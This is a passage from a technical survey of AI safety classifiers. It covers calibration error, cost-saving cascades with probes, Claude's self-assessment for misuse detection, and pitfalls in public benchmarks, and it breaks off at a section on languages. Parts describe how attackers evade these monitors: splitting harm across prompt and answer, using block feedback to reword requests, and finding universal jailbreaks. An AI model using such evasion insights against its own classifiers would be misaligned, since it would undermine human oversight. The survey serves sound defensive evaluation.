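where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b. Suppose a classifier gives 80 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, of which 85% are right, and 20 with an average confidence of 65%, of which 60% are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 9%.

A classifier with a low ECE can still be useless. If 10% of texts are harmful, a program that labels every text safe with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero but catches none of the harmful ones. Lek and colleagues therefore also report the overconfident error rate, the share of all texts that a classifier gets wrong with more than 90% confidence.

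Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine classifiers in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified.

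Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. On responses to jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% for those written by Llama 2 and 49.4% for those written by Solar. A developer who switches to a different chat model may therefore have to recheck the classifier's calibration.

### Cheap corrections

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits, the numbers it converts into label probabilities, by a constant T that the developer fits on labelled data. With two labels, a score of σ(z) becomes σ(z/T). At T = 2, a score of 0.98 falls to 0.875 and a score of 0.5 doesn't change. Scaling makes the scores easier to interpret as probabilities, but it can't improve recall at a given false positive rate because the texts stay in the same order.

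Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest and used it for all the other test sets. This lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine classifiers, but by no more than 3.3 points. It made little difference on prompts for most of the classifiers.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The developer gives the classifier an input without content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. Llama Guard 3 gives a space a 90.5% probability of being safe. The correction divides each label's probability by its value for the space, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A prompt that originally scored 0.30 for "unsafe" then scores 0.80, and the threshold for an "unsafe" verdict falls from 0.5 to 0.095 on the original scale.

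This correction lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six classifiers, again by about three points at most. But it treats an empty message as neutral, which is questionable for safety classifiers because an empty message is safe. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction it flags any prompt it originally gave more than a 0.5% probability of being harmful. Its ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation test. The proportion of harmful prompts in the test sets may likewise explain part of the apparent benefit for other classifiers.

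Newer measurements are mixed:

- *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an ECE of 4.3% for its label-only classifier, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.
- In Lek and colleagues' comparison, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%. Qwen3Guard was among the best at classifying but had less reliable confidence.
- *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training that is meant to make classifiers less sensitive to wording. It reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23% on the BeaverTails test.
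- *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a second model to estimate whether a classifier's verdict is right, which helps when the classifier doesn't reveal a score. Over 13 datasets that the second model hadn't trained on, the best ECE was 20.6%.

A classifier can therefore have good calibration, but a developer can't assume that it will keep it on new kinds of text.

### Correcting for the mix of training data

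Synthetic data makes calibration harder because the developer decides how much of it is harmful. About 35% of HaloGuard's examples are harmful, whereas in a real product the share might be 1%. A classifier learns how common harm is in its training data, so its scores are too high for ordinary traffic.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let p be the classifier's score, π₀ the share of harmful texts in training and π the share in real traffic. The corrected probability p′ satisfies

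p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

With π₀ = 0.35 and π = 0.01, the last factor is about 0.019. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which shrink to about 0.17 to 1, so the corrected probability is about 14%. The correction doesn't change the order of the texts, so a developer can apply it by moving the threshold. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.05 on the corrected probability, or about 0.73 on the classifier's original score.

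To use the formula, the developer needs an estimate of π. A classifier with recall R and false positive rate F flags a share f = πR + (1 − π)F of all texts, which gives

π = (f − F) / (R − F)

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful texts (R) and 4% of harmless ones (F). If it flags 4.9% of all traffic, about 1% of the traffic is harmful. But if F is really 4.5%, the estimate falls to about 0.5%. Having people label a sample of real texts is safer. When harm is rare, a random sample contains few harmful texts, so the developer can instead label a fixed number from each range of classifier scores, then weight the harmful share found in each range by that range's share of the traffic.

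The formula also assumes that harmful texts in training resemble harmful texts in use, and that safe texts in training resemble safe texts in use. Nearly half of *HaloGuard 1.0*'s dataset consists of boundary examples, which are much rarer in ordinary traffic. A high score on a real message may therefore be stronger evidence of harm than the formula indicates. With enough labelled real texts, the developer can instead fit two numbers, a and b, so that σ(az + b) matches how often real texts with raw value z are harmful.

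Batch calibration corrects for a classifier's bias, which it estimates from the average prediction on a batch of unlabelled texts. Liu and colleagues found that it raised the average ECE on prompts for all six classifiers. They suspect this happened because the test sets had unusual shares of harmful texts, which didn't match the mix that the correction assumes.

### A cheap classifier before a costly one

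In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens every text and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier, which decides. If the first costs c₁ per text, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the texts, the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂

If the first classifier costs a third as much to run as the second and passes 10% of inputs on to it, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so the best way to save more money is to make it cheaper.

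A cascade blocks a text only if both classifiers flag it. If the first flags 98% of harmful texts and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade blocks 88%. The first classifier's threshold should be low because a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check, while a harmful text that the first classifier misses never reaches the second.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used cascades to make Anthropic's classifiers cheaper to run. They started from a system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, which attackers could exploit by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the example of a chat model that calls chemical reagents "food flavorings" because the prompt told it to. The team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier,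 which checks the answer in the context of the prompt while the chat model is still writing. This made attacks harder but cost 50% more to run, so they turned to cascades.

The first cascade had the computing requirements and the 10% share from the example above. The final cascade uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe works like a classification head but takes its input from the chat model's layers, which have to run anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

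The probe gives a score at every token, but each training label describes a whole exchange, and the opening of a harmful answer is often harmless. The team averaged the probe's raw value over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, and weighted the loss at each position by

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s. With τ = 1, a position at 2 counts about 400 times as much as one at −4. The probe therefore isn't penalised much for treating a harmless opening as safe, but a confident alarm anywhere in a safe exchange is costly.

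When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built on the small chat model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier. The final score combines the two, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination caught more attacks than either alone, probably because the two make different mistakes.

The next table shows how much computation each system uses relative to the one with separate classifiers. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

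| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about 40 times less to run than the exchange classifier. Some of the saving comes from newer models and more efficient software. These changes alone made the second-stage classifier three times cheaper.

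The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be partly luck. The questions, the rewards and the chat model also changed between some rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty program hadn't found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts working outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

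The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic. It includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrongful ones must be lower, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report it separately. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% of the original Constitutional Classifiers. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

### A chat model that checks its own conversations

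The chat model can also do all of the classification itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation after it responds. The software adds a short instruction, and Claude writes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, what priority it should have for human review, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the system still has its computations for the conversation in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens.

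On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier. If that classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations, self-assessment flags about 70 of those 90, and the 78% excludes the other ten. Some of the "false positives" may also be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

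The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* ("Every chat log must pass a secret review") that self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing. It also reports that Claude learned to write the assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and can inherit that model's blind spots. As a live filter, self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a block shows them which wording to change. Anthropic instead uses it to find conversations for later review, which gives attackers no such feedback. Reviewers can also sort the flagged conversations by priority, which makes a false positive rate of 1% easier to accept.

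### Measured trade-offs

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection (recall), false positive rate, delay and price. Some are specialised safety classifiers, and others are general-purpose models instructed to judge safety. The table shows the group of systems that detected harmful answers best. The differences between their detection rates are not statistically significant.

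| System | Type | Detection | False positive rate | Delay | Price per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard | Specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $0.243 |

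The specialised classifiers' main advantage was speed. Their price depends on whether a company processes texts one at a time, as the table assumes, or in batches. Batching reduces Qwen3Guard's price from $0.086 to $0.011 per 1,000 texts. At the batch price, a cascade that screens every answer with Qwen3Guard and sends 5% to GPT-5.2 would cost about $0.06 per 1,000 answers, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.2 alone.

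The false positive rates would be higher in many products, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline texts. The test also has only 300 safe exchanges, so a classifier with no false alarms on them could still wrongly flag up to about 1% of safe exchanges in general.

A test made with synthetic data may favour models related to the one that wrote the data. In an early run on harmful prompts, Ministral 3B detected about 97%, well ahead of every other system. A related Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, and the researchers suspected that Ministral recognised its style. After another model paraphrased those prompts, Ministral's detection fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

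In tests on jailbreaks, the specialised detector Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful prompts but flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. GPT-5.2, a general model, caught 90.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models, but the general models were much slower.

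The team compared general models with only five dedicated attack detectors on jailbreaks, so the results don't show that general models beat safety classifiers such as Qwen3Guard on this task. Some of the detectors may also flag any attempt to manipulate the chat model as a violation, even when the request is harmless.

The specialised detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injection attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models had instructions to look for harm, not injection, so better instructions might narrow the gap.

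## What public benchmarks measure and what they show

Developers compare safety classifiers on a few public test sets. These differ in where the texts come from, what the labels describe and how many of the texts are harmful, and all three affect the scores.

### The main test sets

| Test set | Texts | Size | Labelled unit | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Texts with labels for eight harm categories | 1,680 | Prompt | Mixed |
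| ToxicChat | Real messages to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna | 5,083 or 2,853 | Prompt | 7% or 13% |
| Aegis | NVIDIA's set, partly from Anthropic's data on harmlessness | 359 | Prompt | 65% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Conversations between people and language models | 4,633 | Prompt and response | Mixed |
| WildGuardTest | Synthetic and human-written exchanges | 1,725 | Prompt, response and refusal | Mixed |
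| HarmBench | Requests meant to get past a model's safeguards | 299 | Prompt | 100% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Plainly harmful requests | 100 | Prompt | 100% |
| XSTest | Hand-written prompts, many of which only sound harmful | 450 | Prompt | 44% |
| BeaverTails | Questions with a model's answers | 3,021 | Response, read with its prompt | Mixed |

BeaverTails tests response classification, while Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest have separate labels for prompts and responses. The other six test prompt classification, but researchers have added responses to XSTest and HarmBench, so an "XSTest" score may be for either task.

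Papers also use different samples of a benchmark under the same name. BeaverTails has 3,021 test pairs in *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on classifiers for specialised fields; 13,799 in *AprielGuard*; and about 33,400 in *FanarGuard* (2025), which presents a moderation filter for Arabic.

The share of harmful prompts in ToxicChat also depends on the version used. Artificial Analysis uses 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them toxic. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) uses only the 2,853 that people annotated and counts a prompt as harmful if it is either toxic or a jailbreak, which makes 362 of them (13%) harmful. A classifier with 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate on both versions would have an F1 of 74% on the larger one and 83% on the smaller.

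Aegis has a "needs caution" label for borderline prompts. The 65% in the table counts these prompts as harmful. Counting them as safe would change what the benchmark tests, even with the same texts.

### When every prompt is harmful

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain no safe prompts, so a classifier can't raise a false alarm on them. Precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall, R:

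F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

On test sets that contain only harmful prompts, a program that flags everything gets an F1 score of 100%. F1 also understates how many prompts a classifier misses. A classifier that misses 10% of them still scores 94.7%, and one that misses half scores 66.7%. *AprielGuard* reports recall for these sets, which is easier to interpret.

Flagging every prompt in a mixed test gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of prompts that are harmful. That is 23% on the 2,853 ToxicChat prompts, 62% on XSTest and 79% on Aegis. An F1 of 75% is therefore a good result on ToxicChat but worse than flagging everything on Aegis.

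*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests models on about 200 items from each of seven datasets. Roughly half the items are harmful, so that false alarms count as much as misses. The general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of 54%. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 6% of the harmless items and missed 25% of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of 85%. If the test had contained only the harmful items, Llama would have scored higher, with an F1 of 96% compared with 86% for GPT-4.1 mini.

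### HaloGuard's scores

*HaloGuard 1.0*, published in July 2026, reports results on seven prompt tests, which are all the sets in the table above except XSTest and BeaverTails. The next table summarises the F1 scores. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out the two tests in which every prompt is harmful.

| Classifier | Lowest score | Highest score | Average of seven tests | Average of five mixed tests |
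|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 4B | 84.5 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
| HaloGuard 0.8B | 83.5 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 87.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 71.5 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.8 | 100.0 | 86.2 | 80.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 99.5 | 85.8 | 80.4 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.2 | 98.5 | 82.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3 | 98.0 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 54.3 | 84.4 | 70.0 | 69.7 |

Both HaloGuard models beat the best rival, PolyGuard, and their lead is larger on the five mixed tests. Leaving out the all-harmful tests also moves NemoGuard above Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, and ShieldGemma above Llama Guard 4.

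Llama Guard 4 scored 98.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful and false alarms are therefore impossible, and 51.3 on ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe. On Aegis, HaloGuard reports scores of 67.8 for Llama Guard 4 and 69.0 for ShieldGemma. If it used the 359-prompt version and counted "needs caution" as harmful, a program that flags every prompt would have scored higher than both models.

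HaloGuard's training data includes material from the training splits of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both Aegis datasets. This may help explain why the larger HaloGuard model's biggest leads over the best rival are on ToxicChat (8.9 points) and WildGuardTest (7.3 points). But it also leads by 6.4 points on OpenAI Moderation, which isn't among the listed sources, and trails Qwen3Guard by 3.4 points on Aegis despite being trained on Aegis data. WildGuard and PolyGuard were also trained on WildGuard's training data, and they scored 88.9 and 88.1 on WildGuardTest, compared with 96.2 for the larger HaloGuard model.

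The list of sources also attributes about 21,000 records to XSTest, which has only 450 prompts, so most are presumably variants of those prompts. XSTest isn't one of the seven tests, so this doesn't inflate the published average, but XSTest can no longer be an independent check on HaloGuard's false alarms.

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives conflicting error rates for its larger model. The abstract gives a false positive rate of 3.5%, and a later table repeats it alongside a false negative rate of 9.6%. Another table gives 4.7% and 7.7%. The smaller model's rates are 4.3% and 9.5% throughout. Compared with the smaller model, the larger one raises fewer false alarms if the first pair is right, but its advantage is that it misses less harmful content if the second pair is right. The paper states both conclusions in different places. The two pairs may come from different thresholds or training runs, but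 a company deciding whether the larger model is worth its cost needs to know which pair applies.

### Response tests

HaloGuard judges only prompts, so evidence on responses must come from other classifiers. The F1 scores below are from *AprielGuard*, with reasoning switched off. SafeRLHF is a dataset from the team that made BeaverTails, and XSTest-Response contains 446 prompts and answers based on XSTest.

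| Classifier | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| AprielGuard 8B | 84% | 92% | 95% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84% | 91% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 71% | 88% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69% | 89% | 90% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 65% | 56% | 83% |

The top classifiers are within a few points of one another, and the Llama Guard models fall well behind only on BeaverTails. *FanarGuard* reports nearly the same scores for Llama Guard 3 (70%, 89% and 90%). It also compares Llama Guard 3 with an eight-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard, which leads by 79% to 70% on BeaverTails and by 78% to 70% on WildGuardTest. Llama Guard 3 leads by 85% to 76% on HarmBench and by 90% to 72% on XSTest. Either model could therefore look clearly better in an evaluation that used only two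 of these tests.

Results on SafeRLHF vary more between papers. Qwen3Guard scores above 90% in the table, but Stepanov and Smechov report a macro F1 of 78% for it. Different samples or labels probably explain this gap, as well as the one between Fang and colleagues' results and Yu and colleagues' results.

Stepanov and Smechov compared 11 classifiers on four sets of responses, and each set had a different winner. An Opir model won on WildGuard's responses, PolyGuard on PolyGuardPrompts, Nemotron Safety Guard on SafeRLHF and Qwen3Guard on Aegis. Opir's training data includes part of WildGuard's training set, and PolyGuard's developers also made PolyGuardPrompts, so at least two of the four winners had a prior connection to the set they won on.

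Tests also differ in what they count as a harmful response. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the instructions that researchers give to language models acting as judges. Some count any answer that promotes harm or illegal activity, while others require the answer to address the request and give specific details. If a user asks how to forge a concert ticket and the model replies "Sure, here's a foolproof method!" but then writes nothing useful, a judge could call the answer harmful under the broad definition but not under the narrow one.

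Yang and colleagues use the narrow definition, under which a harmful answer must be unsafe, relevant and useful. They collected more than 3,500 prompt-response pairs and tested whether nearly 20 existing judges and metrics rank harmful answers above safe, irrelevant or useless ones. The best scored 0.823 out of 1. Judges based on language models tended to overrate answers that promised help but gave none, even when told to treat them as harmless. ROUGE and METEOR, which measure word overlap with a reference text, did better. But their reference text must be a harmful answer to the same prompt, and a classifier in a product doesn't have one.

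### The Artificial Analysis comparison

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis tested specialised classifiers, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models on 7,232 prompts. Of these, 1,699 came from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. The test covered only prompts, and the testers left the response field empty in any classifier template that had one. The results therefore don't show how well these models work as output guards.

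The main score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three sets. XSTest and ToxicChat each count for a third of the score, although XSTest has 6% of the prompts and ToxicChat has 70%. This keeps ToxicChat from dominating, but a few extra errors on XSTest can noticeably change a classifier's rank.

The testers prompted the models in four ways:

- Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 classifiers and OpenAI's service received each prompt through their own template or interface, with nothing added.
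- WildGuard and two older NVIDIA classifiers received it inside the instructions that their developers publish.
- gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, which expect a policy in the input, received a broad one that Artificial Analysis wrote.
- The general-purpose gpt-oss models received a short instruction from Artificial Analysis, as an exploratory comparison.

This follows each developer's documentation, but it means the classifiers applied different policies and were scored against the same labels. ShieldGemma had to apply a guideline that covers more than the four kinds of harm it is advertised to detect. The policies contained no hints about the datasets, which is fair, but a classifier whose built-in policy matches the labels still has an advantage. A low score could mean that the classifier is poor or that its policy differs from the one used to label the data.

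Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models were among those tested. It states that it did the analysis independently, and it publishes the prompts so that others can repeat the test. However, a sponsor can benefit from the choice of datasets even if the testing is fair. In Stepanov and Smechov's comparison, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard had the best scores for separating safe from unsafe ToxicChat prompts and for detecting toxicity in them. ToxicChat is a common test, and these scores aren't evidence that anyone chose it because NVIDIA's model does well on it, but a comparison on other datasets would be a useful check.

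The speed measurements have a smaller flaw. The testers timed most models on their own machines, but they could reach OpenAI's service only over the internet. Its times may therefore include network delays that the others don't.

### Are the labels right?

The 1,420 disagreements with benchmark labels that HaloGuard's developers reviewed came from two rounds of testing. The developers judged the label wrong in 51.5% of them and the classifier wrong in 45.6%, and considered the other 2.9% ambiguous. They judged the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. These percentages imply that they reviewed roughly 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms.

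Some of the corrections are persuasive. For example, the developers relabelled "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" from harmful to safe. With all the corrections, the smaller model's F1 rose from 90.9% to 95.3%, and its false negative rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

Its false positive rate also fell, from 4.3% to 3.2%. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this mainly to the relabelled prompts, which increased the number of safe prompts in the calculation. To lower the rate that much, the relabelled prompts would have to equal about a third of the original safe prompts. Relabelling is unlikely to add that many in a set like ToxicChat, where safe prompts far outnumber harmful ones, although averaging the rates over several tests might explain part of the drop.

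The main objection is that the developers used their own policy as the standard. If that policy is more permissive than a benchmark's, the classifier will pass many prompts that the benchmark labels harmful, and a reviewer who applies the developers' policy will agree with the classifier. This would produce the same lopsided result even if the benchmark's annotators had followed their own rules perfectly.

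*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which language models debate whether a text violates a written policy. The paper examines cases where the system disagreed with human labels, including on the benchmarks JailJudge and HarmBench, and concludes that annotators missed harmful content in several of them. HaloGuard's team, by contrast, concluded that benchmarks label too much as harmful. Both may be right, since the two reviews cover different data, but each conclusion favours the reviewers' own system.

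*Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of training classifiers on users' intentions, had human annotators judge prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset that includes WildGuardTest. The annotators agreed with the original label on 72.5% of the prompts. They judged 15.2% harmful despite a safe label and 12.3% safe despite a harmful label. Because they disagreed in both directions, these results don't support a general claim that benchmarks exaggerate harm.

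Reviewing only the failures also biases the correction in the classifier's favor. Suppose 100 safe prompts are wrongly labeled "harmful", and the classifier passes 60 and flags 40. Reviewers find the 60 because they were scored as misses, and correct the score. Nobody checks the 40 false alarms, because they were scored as successes. A review of all 100 would remove 60 misses and add 40 false alarms.

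A blind review would draw a random sample from the whole test, including prompts on which the classifier and the benchmark agree. Reviewers from outside the company would see neither the original label nor the classifier's verdict. Ideally they would judge each prompt twice, once by the benchmark's policy and once by HaloGuard's. If they disagreed with the label under the benchmark's own policy, that would point to an annotation error. If the label was right under one policy and wrong under the other, that would point to a difference between the policies. With 400 prompts and an error rate of 10%, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

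Hu did something similar. Two language models from different companies relabelled 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, under the datasets' own policies and without seeing the existing labels. Their agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87. This suggests that many labels are reasonable by their own dataset's standards. But the sample is small, and language models can share errors or may have seen these public texts in training.

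### Overlap between training and test data

A classifier can do well on a test because its training data contained the same texts, so a high score may not show how well it handles new prompts. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a prompt injection detector, had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlaps with public data. On 200 prompts that none of the tested classifiers had seen, GuardNet's own model outperformed it, with only a 74.7% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

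Developers can find copied texts by searching for shared sequences of words. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a paper on classifiers for AI agents, compares sequences of up to 13 words and finds no overlap between training and test data at ten words or more. This method can miss paraphrases and translations.

*StepGuard* (2026), also about agents, compares meaning instead, much as HaloGuard's refusal filter does, by finding the most similar training example for each test example. For at least 99.7% of the user instructions in each test, the similarity was below 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. The descriptions of the agents' tools were more alike. Similarity alone can't show whether the overlap raised the scores, so the developers also examined a model trained on filtered data. Its results weren't consistently worse.

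Training a classifier on one part of a dataset can raise its score on another part even when the two parts share no texts, as noted for HaloGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues' GLiGuard classifier has this advantage on WildGuardTest because they trained it on another part of the same dataset.

The largest Opir model, which was trained partly on WildGuard and Aegis 2.0, had a macro F1 of 97.9% on WildGuard prompts, compared with 91.0% for the best classifier outside the Opir family. That score is surprisingly high because WildGuard's human annotators agreed only moderately about which prompts were harmful. The model may have learned patterns specific to the dataset's labels as well as what makes a prompt harmful. On OpenAI Moderation, the Opir model's macro F1 was 60.8%, compared with 76.8% for Nemotron Safety Guard.

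This advantage also affects the overall averages. Over all 12 tests in Stepanov and Smechov's comparison, Nemotron averages 80.6% and the largest Opir model 80.4%, although the paper's conclusion gives Opir the highest average. Without the four Aegis and WildGuard tests, Nemotron averages 78.9% and Opir 75.8%.

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, combined existing datasets into GuardEval, which they used for both training and testing. The classifier they trained on it had a macro F1 of 83% on prompts, against 64% for OpenAI's moderation service and 61% for Llama Guard 3. This lead mostly shows the value of training on the policy being tested, because their classifier had learned GuardEval's definitions from thousands of examples and the other two had not. They also tested on data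 from outside GuardEval, which allows a fairer comparison.

Developers can also fit a classifier to a test without training on any of its texts. HaloGuard's team checked benchmark scores at every major training iteration and used them to adjust the mix of training data. If the team keeps a change because it improves the WildGuardTest score, the next WildGuardTest score is no longer independent evidence. Using a test set only once, after all such decisions, avoids this problem.

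*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that don't come from public benchmarks, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. Harder prompts could also explain the drop.

### Why rankings change

A classifier's rank on a benchmark depends on how closely its policy matches the benchmark's labels. *AprielGuard* reports F1 scores on ToxicChat of 81% for Qwen3Guard's loose mode, 73% for AprielGuard and 63% for Qwen3Guard's strict mode. The order was reversed on Aegis, where strict mode scored 92%, AprielGuard 84% and loose mode 76%.

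The choice of mode also affects HaloGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard. The Qwen3Guard scores in HaloGuard's comparison match the published strict-mode results. Against the 90.0% average that uses the better mode for each test, the smaller HaloGuard model would lead by 0.9 points instead of 4.7. That average is too generous to Qwen3Guard, as explained earlier, but using strict mode alone may be unfair because Qwen3Guard lets users choose the mode.

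Thresholds cause a similar problem. HaloGuard uses a separate threshold for each label, tuned on held-out data. Qwen3Guard's scores come from the label it generates, with no threshold tuning, so part of the difference between the two classifiers' scores could come from the choice of threshold. To test this, one could tune thresholds for both on the same held-out data or compare their recall at the same false positive rate.

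Papers also use "F1" for different quantities. *HaloGuard 1.0*'s main comparison reports F1 for harmful prompts, while Stepanov and Smechov report macro F1, the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for safe ones. On the 2,853 ToxicChat prompts, a classifier with 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate would have an F1 of 83% for harmful prompts and 97% for safe ones, so its macro F1 would be 90%. That seven-point difference is larger than HaloGuard's average lead over PolyGuard, so scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

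Some rankings also depend on the wording of the test. Hu asked general-purpose models to answer A to flag a text and B to let it pass. Swapping the letters changed a model's main type of error from false alarms to misses, or vice versa, in four of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning did so in only one.

Finally, the share of harmful texts and the cost of a miss affect the choice of classifier as well as the choice of threshold. Hu combines them in one formula:

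cost = (1 − π) · F + π · λ · M

Here π is the share of harmful texts, F the false positive rate, M the false negative rate, and λ the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. In Hu's tests, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5 32B had a false positive rate of 18.6% and a false negative rate of 8.7%, while OLMo 2 7B had rates of 9.8% and 54.1%. If half the texts are harmful and both errors matter equally, the formula gives 0.14 for Qwen and 0.32 for OLMo, where lower is better. If only 5% are harmful, it gives 0.18 for Qwen and 0.12 for OLMo, so OLMo scores better even though it misses more than half of all harmful texts. If 5% are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen scores better again, with 0.22 against 0.36.

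## Performance on unfamiliar languages, subjects and contexts

Most benchmark prompts are short English messages about familiar kinds of harm. A classifier in use may also have to judge Thai slang, questions about bond pricing, or a one-line request under three pages of pasted text. Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a classifier learned from and those it meets in use. It comes in several kinds:

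- Language: users write in a language or script that is rare in the training data.
- Subject: the harm depends on specialist knowledge or on who the user is.
- Surrounding text: the input includes documents that the user didn't write.
- Length: the harm develops over more text than the classifier reads at once.
- Disguise: someone rewrites a harmful request so that the classifier misses it.

Distribution shift changes how often each text occurs, while a new policy changes the right label for a given text. More examples can help with distribution shift, but a new policy requires new labels. Many published tests change both the texts and the policy, so a low score can have either cause.

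### Languages

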